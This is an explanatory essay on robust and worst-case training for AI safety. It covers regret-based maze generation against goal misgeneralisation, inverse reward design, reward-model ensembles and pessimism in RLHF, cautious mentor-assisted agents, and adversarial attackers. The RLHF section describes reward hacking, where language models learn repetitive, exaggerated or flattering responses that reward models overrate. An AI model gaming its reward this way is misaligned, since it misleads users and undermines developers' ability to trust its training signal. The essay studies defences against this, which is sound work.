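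When distinguishing mazes were too rare, domain randomisation produced agents that competently pursued the wrong goal. They did well in ordinary mazes, but in distinguishing ones they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. The regret-based methods usually selected distinguishing mazes far more often than they occurred in the training distribution. In Cheese in the Corner, all of these methods learned the intended goal when distinguishing mazes made up 1% of that distribution. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

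The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train, but the extra computation doesn't explain their whole advantage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained domain randomisation on Cheese on a Dish for 1.5 billion steps, 7.5 times the original number. This helped when 0.1% of mazes were distinguishing, but at lower shares it still didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million steps.

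The regret-based methods also failed when distinguishing mazes made up too small a share of training for the adversary to find enough of them. Only ACCEL with exact regret had no such threshold within the range tested. With no distinguishing mazes in training, ACCEL succeeded only if its random edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. The agent seldom opened many of the scarce chests by chance, so the highest return seen was too low, and regret was underestimated in mazes where it was high. Maps of performance across 122 cheese positions also showed blind spots, where a policy did badly despite doing well at other positions.

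The size of the effect depends on how strongly the agent's input favours the substitute goal. In Cheese on a Dish, the input contained six copies of the dish's location and only one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust. The 1% and 10% thresholds therefore apply only to these tasks.

Using utility instead of regret gave worse results. For most training distributions, the adversary filled about 80% of the buffer with mazes where walls cut off the cheese, whereas about 18% of ordinary generated mazes are blocked this way. As with the flood, nothing the agents did in those mazes could help, and they performed badly in every kind of maze.

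Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable AI systems should be better at finding high-regret environments, so the method could improve as the danger grows. This depends on their stated assumption that the reward is correct in the distinguishing environments. If the reward function rewards the mouse for reaching the corner, training against a perfect regret-maximising adversary will teach it to go to the corner everywhere.

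### Letting nature choose the reward

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the reward function that the designer writes as evidence about the reward the designer intends. If $\tilde r$ is the written reward and $r^*$ the intended one, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(r^*\mid\tilde r)\propto P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\,P(r^*).$$

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the main assumption that the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment. Two possible intended rewards that agree there but differ elsewhere explain the written reward equally well, so the posterior includes both if the prior does. A worst-case method can then evaluate a policy under whichever reward is worse for it.

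Suppose a designer who has never seen a swamp gives a traveller a reward of 10 for reaching the far bank by any route. A new route leads through a swamp. Under the posterior, there is a 0.8 probability that the designer wouldn't mind and the true reward is 10, and a 0.2 probability that the swamp is a protected site and the true reward is −20. The expected reward for crossing the swamp is 4, so a traveller who maximises expected reward chooses it over a detour worth 3, while one who maximises reward in the worst plausible case takes the detour to avoid the possible −20.

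*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) allows choices between these extremes. It infers a distribution over rewards, typically from demonstrations, and maximises a weighted average of expected return and conditional value-at-risk. By the equivalence shown earlier, the conditional value-at-risk term lets nature increase the weight of each reward function by a limited factor. With a tail of 20%, the swamp has a conditional value-at-risk of −20. If the expected return has weight $\lambda$, the swamp's score is $24\lambda-20$, so the traveller chooses it only if $\lambda$ is above 0.96. In the paper's tests, the method performed better overall than either a maximin approach or one that ignored risk. But computing the posterior can require solving a decision process repeatedly, which is impractical for complex tasks. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation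 Learning* (2021) adapts the objective to gradient-based training and infers rewards from preferences between demonstrations. It reports large improvements when there are too few demonstrations to determine the reward.

The designer also has to decide how freely nature may choose the reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, including taking the worst reward in each state separately or for the whole trajectory. Suppose a route worth 10 crosses two fields, and the owner of exactly one of them objects, which reduces the reward by 4. The worst case for the whole route is 6, but taking the worst reward in each field separately counts the objection twice and gives 2, so the traveller takes the detour. Rectangularity caused the same excess caution with transition probabilities.

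Worst-case rewards also need a common reference point. Adding 100 to every outcome under one candidate reward doesn't change which behaviour it favours, but it can change which candidate counts as the worst case. The same source therefore mentions comparing rewards with a baseline. Regret also avoids the problem, because subtracting one policy's utility from another's cancels any constant added to every outcome. The scale of each candidate still matters, since doubling all of one candidate's rewards doubles its regret.

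### Uncertain rewards in language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes how optimisation may find repetitive, long-winded or exaggerated responses that the reward model rates highly and people don't, which is a form of reward hacking. A reward model that fits the human comparisons well can still fail, because optimisation moves the language model towards responses unlike those in the comparisons.

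A common precaution is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how this relates to distributionally robust optimisation. The usual training objective penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour, and they call a distribution of possible rewards $r$ for each response a distributional reward model. If $\tau$ is the weight of the penalty, the pessimistic score of a response is

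$$-\tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

This is the earlier formula for a Kullback-Leibler penalty on nature, with $\tau=1/\lambda$. It approaches the average reward as $\tau$ grows and the lowest reward as $\tau$ shrinks to zero. When $\tau$ is large, it is approximately the average minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. Three existing ways of combining reward models are therefore limits or approximations of this formula.

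Suppose four of five reward models score one response 8 and the fifth scores it 0, while all five score another response 5. The first response has the higher average, 6.4. At $\tau=10$ its pessimistic score is 5.8, so it still ranks first, but at $\tau=1$ its score falls to 1.6 and it ranks second. If all five models overrate flattery by the same amount, the error creates no disagreement between them, so no value of $\tau$ corrects it.

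Other recent methods estimate the uncertainty differently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes a derivation in which the error in the reward model's weights, $\Delta$, satisfies $\Delta^\top\Sigma\Delta\le B$. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature of the responses varied before reinforcement learning. For a response with features $h$, the worst such error lowers the reward by

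$$\sqrt{B\,h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h}.$$

With $B=1$, the penalty is 0.5 for one unit of a feature with variance 4, but it is 5 for one unit of a feature with variance 0.04. The penalty therefore discourages unusual responses, whether or not they are bad.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty when a program generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The more responses there are, the more likely it is that the highest score is due to an error, as with the noisy regret estimates in testing. The method learns its measure of uncertainty from one set of school mathematics problems and is also evaluated on harder mathematics and unrelated reasoning tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards when the model lacks evidence and when human preferences are uncertain. The underlying idea has become common,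 and the overview in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes earlier methods that use ensembles, cautious lower estimates or a language model's own statements of confidence.

Most of these methods adjust the score without solving a game over whole reward functions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) formulates that game, with an adversary choosing among rewards that correlate with the written one. The worst of these rewards has an explicit formula, which makes training practical. In tests across several environments, the resulting policies performed better in the worst case and were more stable than those from ORPO, an earlier method. The guarantee depends on the assumed correlation, which developers can't measure directly when they don't know the true reward.

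*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes learning a reward model that remains accurate for the policy that will be trained on it, instead of guarding against the model's errors. Nobody can calculate those errors without the true reward, so developers have to collect new human judgements as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on all the judgements. Pessimism limits the harm from gaps in the existing data, but only new judgements can reveal an error that every reward model shares.

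### When the real environment isn't on the list

A designer who doesn't know what could go wrong can't list every dangerous environment. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this with an enormous model class. Their idealised agent has a prior over a countable set of world models, which could include every environment that a computer program can simulate. The models may depend on the whole history, so the set could include a model in which a bridge is sound in the morning and collapses in the afternoon.

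At each step the agent selects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold $\eta$, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. The agent lets a mentor, perhaps a person, choose the action instead when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of 0.

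Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, for instance a collapse, and let $\mu$ be the true environment. For every $E$ that is simple enough to compute, the class also contains a model $\mu_E$ that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives no reward afterwards. Nothing the agent observes before $E$ can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities, $c_E$, never changes. If $\eta$ is high enough, the agent keeps $\mu_E$ among its models, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

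$$1-\frac{1-\eta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment. The designer doesn't need to describe $E$ or even recognise it.

Under this formula, a strong guarantee can require a very cautious agent, with $\eta$ close to 1. If $w(\mu)=0.001$ and $c_E=0.01$, a 99% guarantee requires $\eta=0.9999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first, so that the agent starts with a better posterior. If this raises the weight of the true environment to 0.5, $\eta=0.99995$ is enough. Complicated events usually have a smaller $c_E$, so at any fixed $\eta$ the agent is better protected against events that are simple to describe.

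One objection is that such an agent will do nothing, because some model in a large enough class predicts disaster after any new action, and perhaps after inaction too. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study in which Chris Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent is less pessimistic because it ignores the least probable models, but their main reply relies on the mentor. They prove that, in the limit, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, while the probability that the agent asks for help tends to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if a mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time.

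This answers the objection only in the long run. The results set no limit on how long the agent depends on the mentor, and Cohen and Hutter note that no regret bound is possible in general environments because some contain irreversible traps. The safety theorem also applies to good and bad events alike. An agent that avoids being the first to cause an explosion may, for the same reason, avoid being the first to cure a disease. Once the mentor has caused an event, even by accident, the theorem no longer protects against it.

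The theorem still assumes that the true environment belongs to the class. This assumption is mild if the class contains all computable models, but no computer can carry out the calculation for such a class. Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only when the class is very simple, and a simple class is more likely to omit the true environment. An agent could instead use an ensemble of a few neural networks and act on the worst plausible model, but the proof wouldn't apply to it. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which leave parts of the world unspecified, are another way to weaken the assumption.

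### When the opponent is real

Some systems face people who want them to fail. The minimax guarantee covers an attacker who studies the policy and then picks the worst environment from the model class. The bound also holds for an attacker with other aims, such as theft, because no environment in the class can produce a worse expected result.

The guarantee for a randomised policy assumes that the attacker can't predict its random choices. In the original bridge game, a saboteur who knows only that the traveller crosses with probability 0.7 can't raise the expected regret above 2.1. One who also knows the result of the toss can make the bridge weak when the traveller will cross and sound when they will take the detour. The expected regret is then $0.7\times3+0.3\times7=4.2$. A program has the same weakness if an attacker can predict its random numbers.

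An attacker who can't predict a random choice can still learn it if the choice is repeated. In the earlier ten-day example, suppose a saboteur can swap the two bridges every night. A traveller who tosses a coin every morning still averages 50 in total. If the traveller tosses once and keeps to the same bridge, the saboteur learns the choice on the first day, and the expected total falls to 5. A designer who draws one policy from a minimax mixture and installs it permanently makes the same mistake.

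A guarantee for a fixed environment doesn't cover an attacker who reacts during the episode. The inspecting traveller had a guaranteed utility of 2, but if a saboteur waits until the traveller has found the bridge sound and then cuts through the supports, crossing gives −1. The guarantees of robust decision processes and H∞ control still hold against such reactions, but only within the limits that the designer set on nature.

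Reactive attackers also complicate the definition of regret. Suppose a guard repairs whichever bridge the traveller used the day before and neglects the other. A traveller who alternates always picks the neglected bridge and earns 0. With the same repairs, always using the left bridge would have earned 5 a day on average. But the guard would have responded by keeping the left bridge repaired, so the traveller would actually have earned 10 a day after the first. Policy regret accounts for such responses. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) gives an algorithm whose total policy regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes. The result covers opponents who respond only to the agent's latest policy, always respond in the same way, and respond similarly to similar policies, but a determined attacker has no reason to meet these conditions.

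Attackers can also interfere with what the agent observes, for instance by painting over the cracks in a weak bridge. The true transitions stay the same, but the agent acts on false information. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) gives the agent a belief about the true state and lets it plan for the worst case. In this setting there may be no single stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state, so value iteration may not converge. The paper bounds how far the learned policy's performance can fall below the best performance without attacks. A policy may have this guarantee without being protected against wrong transition probabilities, and vice versa.

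### What a safety argument should disclose

A developer who cites worst-case training as evidence of safety should give enough detail for others to check whether the guarantee applies. For the bridge policy with a collapse scored as −100, an adequate statement could look like this:

| Item | Statement for the bridge policy |
|---|---|
| Model class | One bridge, either sound or weak. The class excludes bridges that change during the journey. |
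| Payoff | Regret, with rewards of 10 for crossing a sound bridge, 3 for the detour and −100 for a collapse. The policy crosses a weak bridge 6.5% of the time. |
| Timing | Nature fixes the bridge first. An attacker may know the policy but not the result of its random draw. |
| Solution error | The policy's worst-case regret is 6.70. The best response to a prior of 0.93 on a sound bridge has a regret of 6.51, so the policy is within 0.19 of the minimax value. |
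| Held-out tests | The worst regret at bridges not used in training, how the testers searched for it, and the result for a policy trained on a uniform prior. |

The statement should include the probability of a collapse because readers can't infer it from the regret of 6.70. If the reward is uncertain, the payoff entry should also specify the alternative rewards nature could choose and their source. For a large neural network, the developer may be unable to calculate the solution error. In that case, the developer should say so in the statement and report the worst environment found by a search.

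A policy that rarely fails in random tests may still fail often against an attacker, who will look for the remaining failures, or in a new district whose bridges differ from those tested.
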